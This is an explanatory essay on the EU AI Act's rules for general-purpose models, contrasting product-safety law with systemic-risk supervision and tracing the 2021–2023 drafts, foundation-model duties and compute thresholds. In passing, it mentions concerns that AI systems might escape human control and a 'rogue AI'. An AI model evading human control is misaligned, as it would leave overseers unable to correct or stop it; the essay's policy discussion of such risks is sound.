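# Product safety and systemic risk in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

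## How product-safety law and systemic-risk supervision work

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted it in 2021 as a product-safety law, in which the rules for an AI system depend on the use its maker sells it for. In 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These rules put duties on the model's developer however the model is later used, and they place the most capable models under supervision for "systemic risk". Governments, companies and legal scholars have argued ever since about whether the addition was a mistake. Supporters of the product-safety framing say that risk lies in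 the application, so the law should regulate AI as products with defined uses. Supporters of the systemic-risk framing say that some models are capable or widespread enough to need their own duties and supervision, whatever their use. The enacted Act contains both. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) describes a law with Europe's product-safety regime at its core and later-drafted provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from that regime.

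Product-safety law has covered toys and machinery for decades. Systemic-risk supervision comes from banking, and the EU extended the idea to online platforms in 2022. Much of the dispute is over whether a model like the one behind ChatGPT is more like a toy or a machine, or more like a bank or an online platform.

### A teddy bear under product-safety law

The EU writes many of its product laws to a common template, the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) is the official manual. It is not legally binding, but ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from a British accountancy body, calls it key to understanding the rules for goods as different as machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys and drones. A teddy bear can serve as an example of how the template works. The European Union's *Directive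 2009/48/EC* (2009) currently governs toys. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace it on 1 August 2030 and keeps most of the procedure.

The rules that apply to the bear depend on what it is for. The directive covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if play is not their only use. The maker's stated purpose matters, but the test is what a parent could reasonably assume from the toy's functions, dimensions and characteristics. A maker therefore cannot avoid the stricter rules for babies by labelling an obvious baby toy "not for children under three", and the directive forbids such a warning where it conflicts with the toy's evident use.

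The law itself then sets the essential requirements. The general requirement is that a toy must not endanger its users or anyone else when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A toy bear that is dangerous when chewed does not meet this requirement, because chewing is foreseeable. More specific requirements cover physical and mechanical hazards, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. Many of these requirements describe a result and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it.

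Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The law can require that a teddy bear's eyes not choke a child, for example, while a standard specifies how hard a tug the eyes must survive and how to measure it. European standardisation bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a toy that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Following the standard is legally optional, but this presumption makes it very attractive. Member states can object to a weak standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

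The standardisation bodies are private organisations governed by EU law, and this arrangement has critics. Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act, which also relies on technical standards, a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around softer standards. They think this endangers both the substance and the legitimacy of the rules. The worry is greater for AI than for toys, because an AI standard may have to define acceptable treatment of a person, which a physical test cannot determine.

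Before selling a teddy bear, the maker must analyse its hazards and a child's likely exposure to them, and then assess conformity. If the maker has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, it checks its own product. It must use an outside examiner, which EU law calls a notified body, if no such standards exist, if it has followed them only in part, if the Commission has published one of them with a restriction, or if the maker itself thinks the toy needs third-party verification. To keep these examiners independent, the EU's toy directive prohibits tying the pay of their managers and assessors to the number of toys they assess or to the results. Certificates must be reviewed at least every five years, and sooner if the materials or the manufacturing process change.

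The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the toy's compliance, and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though many shoppers probably take it for a government seal of approval. Toys that comply can be sold across the whole European market, since no member state may obstruct their sale. This market access also helps to explain why the EU favours this kind of law. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and they give it power over the internal market. The purpose given in the AI Act's first article is likewise to improve how that market works.

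Most of these duties begin with "placing on the market", which means first supplying a product in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. A product that never reaches the market may never trigger them. According to the law firm Cooley's note *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), the Blue Guide keeps its long-standing position that a manufacturer who makes a product for its own use has not placed it on the market. Cooley thought that newer guidance appeared to conflict with this. The question matters for a company that trains an AI model and runs it only in-house. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) applies the same trigger to both AI systems and general-purpose models. It also adds a second trigger, "putting into service", which covers a company's own use, but the definition mentions only AI systems.

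After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, order a test at the maker's expense, and have the toy withdrawn or recalled. The maker must still keep its documents for ten years, correct or recall toys that it has reason to believe do not comply, and tell the authorities at once if a toy presents a risk. Anyone who sells the bear under their own brand, or alters it in a way that may affect compliance, legally becomes its manufacturer.

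The recitals of the European Union's 2025 toy regulation cite a Commission evaluation that found the earlier toy directive generally effective in protecting children, but also found that many unsafe toys remain on sale. *Toy safety*, a European Parliament press release on the new rules, reports that toys made up 15% of the previous year's notifications in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, second only to cosmetics at 36%. It is hard to judge the law's effectiveness from these figures, because alerts rise both when makers cut corners and when inspectors look harder. The recitals also acknowledge a more revealing problem, which is that some new toys met every specific requirement and still put children at risk. The general safety requirement lets authorities act against such toys. Product law can therefore deal with hazards that nobody foresaw, though it does so one product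 at a time and usually after the product has reached the shops.

### Supervising banks and platforms for systemic risk

A bank that makes only sensible loans can still bring down other banks. Suppose it cannot repay what it borrowed from a second bank. The second bank takes a loss and sells assets to raise cash, which lowers the price of the same assets held by a third bank. Depositors who cannot tell which banks are in trouble then start to withdraw from all of them. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal study of systemic risk, quotes Kaufman and Scott, who define systemic risk in finance as the risk of breakdown in an entire system, as opposed to its individual parts. The evidence for it is that most or all of the parts move together. EU financial law adds that the disruption could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

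The danger a bank poses to the financial system comes from its size and connections, and it changes from week to week as the bank lends and borrows. Regulators therefore supervise the whole institution, because inspecting each loan as if it were a product would miss this danger. In the euro area, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the most significant banks since 2014; a bank with more than €30 billion in assets normally qualifies. EU rules also require the largest international groups to hold extra capital, based on their size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border business and how hard their services would be to replace. Supervision and the extra capital requirements apply even if a bank has done nothing wrong. Supervisors can request data, visit the bank and order changes for as long as it operates. If a bank shrinks enough to lose its significant status,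 direct supervision returns to its national supervisor.

The idea of systemic risk was applied outside finance well before the AI Act. Carey points to a 2003 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which used it for risks to critical systems such as health, transport and telecommunications. The OECD argued that tighter connections created by technology speed up the response to a danger but also give it more ways to spread. Carey gives the example of aviation, which can bring help to an outbreak within hours but can carry the infection elsewhere just as fast.

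In 2022 the EU put the term into the Digital Services Act, its law on online intermediaries. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the systemic risks arising from the design and use of its service, both every year and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact. The law lists the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and effects on public health and on minors. The company must take reasonable and effective measures to reduce these risks, for instance by changing how it recommends posts. It pays for a yearly independent audit and answers to the Commission, which can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A designation lapses only after the service has stayed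 below the threshold for a full year.

Under the Digital Services Act, a company has to look for problems that the legislator did not specify, and the supervisor has to judge whether it looked hard enough. Unlike a toy maker, the company has no mark to affix, and there is no list of approved recommendation algorithms. Such rules can cover harms that nobody had thought of when the law passed, but they are vague. As Carey observes, the Digital Services Act never even defines systemic risk. The AI Act does define it, with reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

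Bank and platform regulation share a vocabulary, but bank failures spread from bank to bank, while the harms listed in the Digital Services Act spread from a service to its users and to society. Platform regulation mainly borrowed finance's method of identifying the few institutions whose failures would have the widest effects and continuing to monitor them.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

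In a variation on the teddy bear example, the bear talks. A software company trains a large language model, and a toy company pays to use it. The toy company adds a microphone, a speaker, speech software, an instruction to talk like a friendly bear and a filter for unsuitable topics, and sells the result under its own brand. A nursery buys ten of the bears.

The language model is an AI model, and the model together with the components that let a child talk to it is an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, while a system consists of a model and other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The software company is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. The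 toy company is the provider of the system and, because the system includes a model, also a downstream provider. The nursery is a deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority in the course of their work. A parent who buys the same bear for home use is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, was the provider of both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, a system initially built on that model.

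The European Union's 2025 toy regulation requires toys that include AI to comply with the AI Act as well, so the talking bear must satisfy both laws. If the AI is a safety component of a toy that requires outside assessment, the AI counts as a high-risk system, the class subject to the Act's full product-style requirements.

If the bear tells a four-year-old something dangerous, both the toy company and the software company could have done something to prevent it. The toy company chose the audience, wrote the instruction and could have tested the bear with children, but it did not train the model and cannot see inside it. The software company could change the training, but it may never have heard of the bear, and the same model may also run in tax software and a hospital's scheduling tool. For ordinary toys, product law relies on the manufacturer. According to the recitals of the 2025 regulation,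 the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the whole conformity assessment because it knows the design and production in detail. That reasoning only partly holds for a toy with a bought-in model, because the software company is the one that knows the model. Defenders of the product-safety framing can reply that manufacturers have always bought parts from suppliers and obtained the information they needed by contract. Defenders of the systemic-risk framing can reply that few parts are used in so many unrelated products at once, so a single fault in the model spreads to all of them.

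The Act requires model providers to give technical documentation to downstream providers who integrate the model into a system. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists this documentation among the Act's annexes. The requirement only works if everyone knows where the model ends and the system begins. *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for general-purpose models to be clearly defined and set apart from AI systems for the sake of legal certainty.

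Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, compared with 43 of models. Many of the model definitions relied on the definition of a system, or covered a subtype such as general-purpose models without saying what a model is. The cases they discuss suggest that the distinction between systems and models matters in practice. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind GPT-3.5, OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures to the system, although that data may already have been embedded in the model. In a Chinese obscenity case over an app called AlienChat, the court blamed the app's developers and not the underlying model, because it found that components of the system had drawn out the obscene content.

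### The two framings side by side

The table simplifies each framing, and real laws mix the two. Toy makers, for example, have duties after the sale, and the Commission can sometimes act against a dangerous category of toys across the whole EU. Supervision in particular no longer divides clearly between the two framings. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the 2026 law amending the AI Act gave new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models.

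| | Product-safety framing | Systemic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | A product or AI system with an intended purpose | An institution, platform or model, whatever its use |
| What triggers duties | Placing the product on the market; for AI systems, also putting them into service | Crossing a threshold of size, reach or capability, often followed by designation |
| Who answers | The maker of the finished product; for AI, the provider of the system | The bank, the platform company or the developer of the model |
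| When duties end | Most fall due before the first sale; the duties to keep records, correct and recall continue | When the institution, platform or model no longer belongs to the supervised class |
| What counts as proof of compliance | A technical file, a declaration and a CE mark, usually resting on harmonised standards, with an outside certificate where the law requires one | Risk assessments, evidence of measures taken and, for platforms, independent audits, all open to challenge by the supervisor |
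| Who supervises | National market surveillance authorities | A central body: the European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks, the Commission for very large platforms, its AI Office for general-purpose models |

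## 2021–2022: a draft built on intended purpose, and the models it missed

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on 21 April 2021. The draft was meant to address the risks of specific uses of AI, which it sorted into four levels. It banned a few uses as unacceptable, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems had to meet the full set of product-style requirements. Makers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. Everything else counted as minimal risk and brought no new duties.

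The draft classed a system as high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed outside assessment, such as some machinery, or if its use appeared on a list in Annex III. The list covered areas like recruitment, education, credit and policing, where a bad decision can do a person lasting harm.

The European Commission had practical reasons for modelling the draft on product safety law. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the draft, makers of machinery, medical devices and toys already had to assess conformity and could check the new AI requirements as part of the same procedure. Some member states were also considering their own AI laws, and the Commission feared that differing national rules would hamper trade and leave companies unsure of their obligations. A common product law would avoid both problems.

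The memorandum also argues that the law should be proportionate. It should intervene only in "concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern", and its requirements for high-risk systems (on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness) should go no further than strictly necessary. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected high-risk applications to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. The estimate was meant to answer critics who feared over-regulation of a young market, but because it covers applications rather than models, it doesn't show how many high-risk systems might depend on a single developer.

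### Why a language model had no risk class

The high-risk rules depend on the definition of "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve that purpose, and "misuse" is use that departs from it. Assessors also need an intended purpose to judge whether a system conforms to the rules.

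As Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had no intended purpose. It could summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants, but OpenAI did not sell it for any one of these uses. Annex III was a list of uses, so GPT-3 could not appear in it. An assessor could not have judged the model's performance as the draft defined it, or distinguished use from misuse. If OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to the public as a chatbot, the draft would have required little more than a notice that it was a machine.

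GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's draft. Boine and Rolnick, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, attribute the draft's omission of general-purpose models to path dependence. The Commission kept to the approach it had set out in a White Paper of February 2020, in which an application's risk depended on its sector and intended use. They think the approach also reflected the AI scandals of the late 2010s, including one over COMPAS, a program that some American judges and probation officers used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was mainly a statistical regression on a handful of variables and had one use, and critics of such programs worried mostly about their data. Boine and Rolnick accept that intended purpose suited software of this kind.

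The Commission mentioned pre-trained models only as components. Recital 60 of the draft lists them alongside software tools, data and network services, and says that the suppliers of these "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users. Kutterer explains that the Commission expected the maker of a high-risk system to obtain the information it needed from its suppliers. The Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. Kutterer calls this cooperation a duty, but a recital only helps courts to interpret a law and is not binding by itself.

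### A CV-screening tool under the 2021 draft

Suppose a small software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It pays for access to another firm's language model, writes instructions for scoring a CV, and sells the tool to employers under its own name. Annex III includes systems for screening job applications, so the tool is high-risk. The table shows how the draft divided the duties. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a partial revision from November of that year, kept the duties on declarations, registration and monitoring largely unchanged.

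| Company | Role in the draft | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Third-party supplier | Cooperate "as appropriate" (recital 60) |
| Maker of the CV tool | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Meet the requirements on data, documentation, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness; assess conformity; sign a declaration and affix the CE mark; register the tool in an EU database; monitor it after sale; report serious incidents within 15 days; keep documents for ten years |
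| Employer | User (the final Act says "deployer") | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and keep records |

Under the draft, a toolmaker could assess for itself whether its tool met the requirements. Outside its rules for physical products, the draft reserved third-party assessment for remote biometric identification. Its reasons were that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other kinds of AI system, and that the risks of those systems were different. The toolmaker's declaration of conformity covered every requirement, including those on data.

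The toolmaker can test the model's output. For instance, it can submit identical CVs under men's and women's names, and change its instructions to the model if the CVs with women's names score lower. But without information from the developer, it cannot know which texts the model learned from, how the developer selected them, or whether they contained records of biased hiring. It also cannot know which evaluations the developer ran, in which languages, or with what results. If the developer updates the model, the toolmaker's earlier test results may no longer hold.

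Market surveillance authorities would have had much the same problem. The draft gave them full access to the training, validation and testing datasets "used by the provider". Here the provider of the high-risk system is the toolmaker, which never had the model's training data. The model's developer has that data.

The toolmaker could try to get the information by contract, but a small customer has little bargaining power over a large developer. Belgium asked in its written comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) whether the user, the developer or the supplier must reduce a risk. It also asked whether companies could settle this by contract, which might leave the user with all the responsibility.

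### From exclusion to postponed duties

In the second half of 2021, Slovenia held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. It wrote the first revision of the draft after 18 member states had sent comments. The revision excluded general-purpose AI systems, which it described as able to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. Under its new Article 52a and the accompanying changes, these systems had no intended purpose, and placing one on the market did not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements.

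Anyone who used such a system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated system, became the provider. In the CV example, the developer would still only have had to cooperate. The rule also applied to companies that built nothing, so an employer that used a bought-in language model directly to rank applicants would have taken on all of a provider's duties, with even less ability than the toolmaker to fulfil them.

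The French presidency changed the Council's approach in the first half of 2022. Kutterer reports that the presidency's June text had a new title on general-purpose systems and extended some high-risk obligations to providers whose systems could be put to high-risk uses. The Czech presidency then reworked these rules over several drafts. In the third, from September, the Council of the EU (2022) changed the main provision to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November. Ministers adopted it on 6 December as their "general approach", or negotiating position, according to the Council's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

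The adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), addressed the missing purpose in Article 4b, which replaced references to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules with its *possible* use as a high-risk system or as part of one. A language model that could screen CVs would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements in some form, even if its developer had never thought of recruitment. The article also applied to pre-trained models, although the Council still called everything a "system". The developer would have to check its own conformity, sign a declaration, monitor the system after sale and keep its documentation for ten years. Downstream providers, who could previously only ask for the information they needed to comply, would gain a legal claim to it, with protection for the developer's trade secrets.

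None of these duties would have applied until the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules made under the control of a committee of member states. The Commission would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do so. After a consultation and an impact assessment, the implementing act would "specify and adapt" the requirements to reflect what was technically feasible and how the market had developed. According to the Council's cover note, this would leave the final say with the member states. Kutterer thinks it also avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. They had agreed that developers of general-purpose systems should have some of the high-risk duties, but not on what those duties would require in practice.

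Companies also objected to the principle. A week before the ministers' vote, BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the logic of a risk-based law, and asked for an impact assessment. Microsoft (2023) later complained that the Council's text would in effect classify all systems without a specific intended purpose as high-risk in advance. Both had an interest in lighter rules, but Microsoft's description of Article 4b is fair, because a model that can do almost anything can nearly always serve some high-risk use. The next article, however, gave developers a way to avoid being treated as high-risk.

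### The exclusion in Article 4c

Article 4c exempted providers from all of Article 4b if they had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to stop it. Kutterer concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies, but these conditions would have made that somewhat harder. They resemble the toy-law rule against labelling an obvious baby toy "not for children under three".

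The effect of the exclusion would have depended on what counted as a sufficient reason. The developer of a popular language model can be almost certain that some customer will use it to sort CVs. If this general knowledge was enough, the exclusion would have been useless to the biggest developers. If authorities needed evidence of a particular misuse, almost any developer could have avoided the duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

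The second reading would have been bad for the toolmaker, because Article 4c exempted the developer from all of Article 4b, including the duty to share information with downstream providers. A toolmaker that went ahead anyway would have broken the developer's terms of use and still owed every duty of a high-risk provider, without any right to the developer's documentation.

### Whether intended purpose was the wrong basis

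Despite these problems, there are good reasons to regulate by intended purpose. A company that knows what its product is for can look up its duties before it starts building. The burden falls on hiring tools but not recipe apps. The approach is also meant to be neutral between technologies. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the "EU Legislation in Progress" series, describes the Commission's draft as combining a technology-neutral definition of AI with a focus on specific uses. An applicant unfairly rejected by software suffers the same harm whether the software is a language model or a simple regression, and the draft classified both kinds of tool as high-risk. Rules written for one type of model may need rewriting when developers move on to another. Kutterer adds that decisions made at deployment can significantly affect how a system performs and whose rights it affects. During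 the negotiations, this was an argument for more oversight of the companies using AI.

Boine and Rolnick deny that the draft was neutral. In their view, the Commission built it entirely around end uses, which left no place for a system without a fixed use. They write that adding general-purpose systems was "like trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". The Council's text supports their view. The draft had used intended purpose to limit the law to a few risky uses. Article 4b replaced intended purpose with possible use, which covers nearly every general-purpose system, and Article 4c then let developers narrow the law again by making their own declaration.

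The "square peg" argument shows that intended purpose is a poor basis for setting the duties of a model's developer, but it is weaker against the rules for finished systems. A hiring tool has a purpose, and the argument gives no reason for the law to judge it by anything else. A legislator could keep intended purpose as the test for systems and write separate duties for models, as the European Parliament proposed in 2023.

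Governments had known about the gap and argued over it for a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Slovenian text is a year older than ChatGPT, and the ambassadors approved the Czech text twelve days before the release. Boine and Rolnick are less convincing on this history when they write that European policymakers realised there was a gap after the release and then decided to add provisions on general-purpose systems. By January 2023, when ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, the Council had already fixed its position, but Parliament had yet to vote on its own.

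## January–October 2023: proposals to regulate the models themselves

Before ChatGPT, legislators could think of a model's developer as a supplier whose product reached the public through other companies. Now OpenAI was serving the public directly, and other companies were building their own products on the same few models. Kutterer thinks the Parliament's slow progress gave it time to take these changes into account and to follow the debate abroad.

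That debate grew more anxious in the spring of 2023, when well-known AI researchers signed open letters urging caution, including one that called for a moratorium. Some critics worried about disinformation, bias and copyright, and others about systems that might one day escape human control. Kutterer adds that research suggested larger models could gain new abilities unpredictably, which is a problem for a law that classifies systems by the uses their makers foresee.

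An April draft from the Parliament, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), argues for regulating the models themselves because they were complex and had unexpected effects, and because the companies building on them were in a weak position, with little control over their development. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary, *Artificial intelligence act*.

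### Article 28b

The new duties were in Article 28b and applied to "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had coined in 2021. According to the legal directory Chambers and Partners, the Parliament defined them as AI models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The April draft had called a foundation model a kind of AI system.

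A developer had to comply before placing its model on the market, whether it offered the model on its own, inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence. Most of the duties had a close counterpart in product law.

| Duty of the foundation model's developer | Counterpart in product law |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, and document those it cannot reduce | A toy maker's analysis of hazards |
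| Use only datasets with suitable governance, after examining their sources and possible biases | The 2021 draft's data requirements for high-risk systems |
| Test the model and achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity | The 2021 draft's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements |
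| Write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers | The technical file and instructions for use |
| Run a quality management system | The same duty for makers of high-risk systems |
| Register the model in an EU database | The same duty for makers of high-risk systems |
| Keep the documentation for ten years | The same period for toys and high-risk systems |

Article 28b thus largely applied product law one step earlier in the supply chain. It relied on harmonised standards to fill in the details, and its duty to reduce the model's use of energy and other resources would not have applied until those standards existed. However, it did not require developers to provide a declaration of conformity or a CE mark.

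It also departed from product law by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, as well as health and safety. Several of these risks also appear in the Digital Services Act. Because a foundation model has no intended purpose, the developer had to foresee risks without knowing how the model would be used, whereas a toy maker can start from how children behave.

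Kai Zenner's *A law for foundation models* (2023), published on the OECD's AI site, argues that developers know some of the risks. OpenAI, for example, knew that GPT-4's training data was biased towards English, the language of more than 60% of websites. Zenner, who worked as an adviser in the European Parliament, thought this knowledge justified requiring developers to look for inaccuracy and discrimination, with help from independent experts. His example works well for flaws that a developer can see in its data. It is less useful for misuse, where the possible harms have no obvious limit, and Article 28b did not say how thoroughly a developer had to look for them.

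Developers of models for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, had three more duties. They had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Companies that turned someone else's foundation model into a generative system had the same duties.

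### What the CV toolmaker would have gained

The toolmaker in the earlier example had to answer for training data it had never seen. The Parliament's text would have required the language model's developer to give the toolmaker documentation, technical access and other help with compliance. It would also have addressed the toolmaker's weak bargaining position by making unfair contract terms non-binding when a supplier imposed them on a small company. For example, a developer could not have reserved for itself the right to decide whether the documents it supplied met the contract.

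Zenner describes a similar case, in which a European company builds GPT-4 into a recruitment tool and a city buys the tool to handle applications for city hall jobs. OpenAI is responsible for the model, the company for the tool, and the city for how it uses the tool, including assessing beforehand how that use affects fundamental rights. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision. Zenner's principle is that whoever controls the model at a given moment should be responsible for it.

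Even some large companies accepted part of this. Microsoft's September 2023 recommendations supported requiring model developers to document their models for downstream providers, but called for "appropriate" rather than "extensive" documentation. This change would have given developers more room to decide what to withhold. The law firm Fieldfisher's analysis, *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, described the documentation duties in the Parliament's text as "extremely extensive".

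### Groups that wanted stricter rules

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and had organised the letter calling for a moratorium, supported Article 28b but thought it covered too little. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) called for the duties to apply to all general-purpose AI systems. It argued that if foundation models faced stricter rules than other general-purpose systems, a developer might avoid those rules by stopping European companies from building on its system. The paper gives Anthropic's Claude as an example of a system that would escape the duties because it was sold only directly to users. The example is doubtful, since Anthropic was already offering other companies access to Claude, but the stricter rules would still have given developers a reason to restrict such access.

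They also wanted developers to carry out "know your customer" checks, which meant finding out what downstream companies planned to do with a model, checking regularly that they kept to those plans, and cutting off access if necessary. The April draft had contained such checks and required a copy of the customer's identification, but the Parliament dropped the checks before the June vote. Brakel and Uuk compare them to the checks in financial markets, where risks can also come from many customers at once.

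The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) states that foundation models do not fit "the product-safety paradigm" of release for a specific use or market. The institute, a research body based in London and Brussels, wanted the EU to keep Article 28b in full. It also wanted developers to notify regulators when they began a large training run, and to release new models in stages, limiting access at first.

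Both organisations also wanted an outside body to assess each model before it went on sale. Product law already uses this kind of assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute rejected the product-safety paradigm but still proposed using notified bodies, as toy makers do. It compared foundation models to the highest-risk class of medical devices in the United States. It cited research on auditors in other industries as evidence that outside audits work better than self-assessment. That research supports the general point about incentives, but it can't show that an auditor in 2023 would have known how to test a foundation model.

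### The objection about small developers

Article 28b applied to every developer of a foundation model, from Google to start-ups, which Zenner thought was its biggest problem. He describes the article as the product of a first brainstorming at the end of the Parliament's negotiations, and says AI researchers were right to criticise its definition as too broad. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A company that could afford that could also afford to comply with Article 28b, and it already had a long lead. A smaller rival might not be able to afford compliance, so the law could strengthen the companies it was meant to control.

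*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, makes the same argument and adds that a small firm with few customers will usually do less damage if something goes wrong. Its support is not fully independent, because its author cites Zenner and thanks him for feedback. Neither source estimates the cost of compliance, so it is hard to tell how many small developers Article 28b would have deterred.

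A recruitment tool built on a small developer's model can reject people just as unfairly as one built on GPT-4. If the small developer is exempt, the toolmaker, which may be even smaller, has to find the faults alone. For this reason, Bruegel wanted every developer to identify risks, test its model and document it, with less rigorous testing for less important models. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised a similar concern that exempting open-source models could shift the burden to the small firms building on them.

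### Zenner's "systemic foundation models"

Zenner's solution was to apply Article 28b only to the most capable and widely relevant models. The Digital Services Act already allowed the Commission to designate very large platforms by decision. The AI Act, he proposed, should let it designate "systemic foundation models" in the same way, working with the AI Office. He suggested several criteria:

- the money invested in the model
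- the compute used to train its final version, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers)
- its capabilities, such as how many tasks it can do without further training and how well it learns new ones
- its reach, measured for example by downloads or by how often other companies' software calls on it

A regulator can assess investment, compute and some capabilities before a model goes on sale, but its reach becomes clear only afterwards. Zenner presumed, without offering data, that the early measures would correlate with both a model's later importance and its developer's ability to pay for compliance.

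The Commission would revise the list as the market changed and remove models that had fallen behind. A company that fine-tuned a listed model (trained it further for its own purposes) would not take on the duties. The Commission could list open-source models only if they had a commercial background and strong financial support from companies. Developers of unlisted models would only have to share information with companies building on those models, and the open-source community would be exempt even from that.

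Most of Zenner's reasons concerned competition, as his subtitle, "the EU AI Act can improve regulation for fairer competition", suggests. He wanted to avoid burdening European companies trying to catch up, and to stop the biggest developers from passing their responsibilities to their customers. He took warnings about extreme risks seriously, but thought the AI Act was poorly suited to the remote danger of a rogue AI more intelligent than humans, which he would have left to international cooperation. In his proposal, "systemic" mainly described a model's importance in the market and to the products built on it. Brakel and Uuk instead wrote of "systemic harms" to society, by which they meant threats to democracy and the rule of law.

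The comparison with platforms is weak on measurement. A platform can check whether it has reached the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, but Zenner admitted that there were no established criteria or benchmarks for foundation models. Of the measures he listed, compute came closest to a number that a developer could calculate in advance.

### Compute as a threshold

Researchers had been interested in training compute for years before the talks. Studies of language models had found that performance improves fairly predictably as developers increase compute, provided they also increase the model's size and its training data. Compute is also easy to estimate. Training a typical language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about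 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Parliament's April draft defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", but gave no figure. The AI Office would issue guidelines on the threshold, keep a record of known runs and report on them every year. Developers had no extra duties for crossing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further and proposed that developers notify regulators of large runs. Its proposal drew on a similar scheme that Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone had suggested for Britain in June 2023.

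During their negotiations, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission considered using training compute to decide which developers would have the heavier duties. They discussed thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. GPT-3, by then three years old, had used about 300 times the lowest value and about a 300th of the highest. The lowest threshold would have covered a large number of ordinary language models. US President Joe Biden chose 10^26 for a reporting duty in his executive order of 30 October 2023, but that threshold would probably have covered no model then on sale. The legislators eventually settled on a number near the top of the range.

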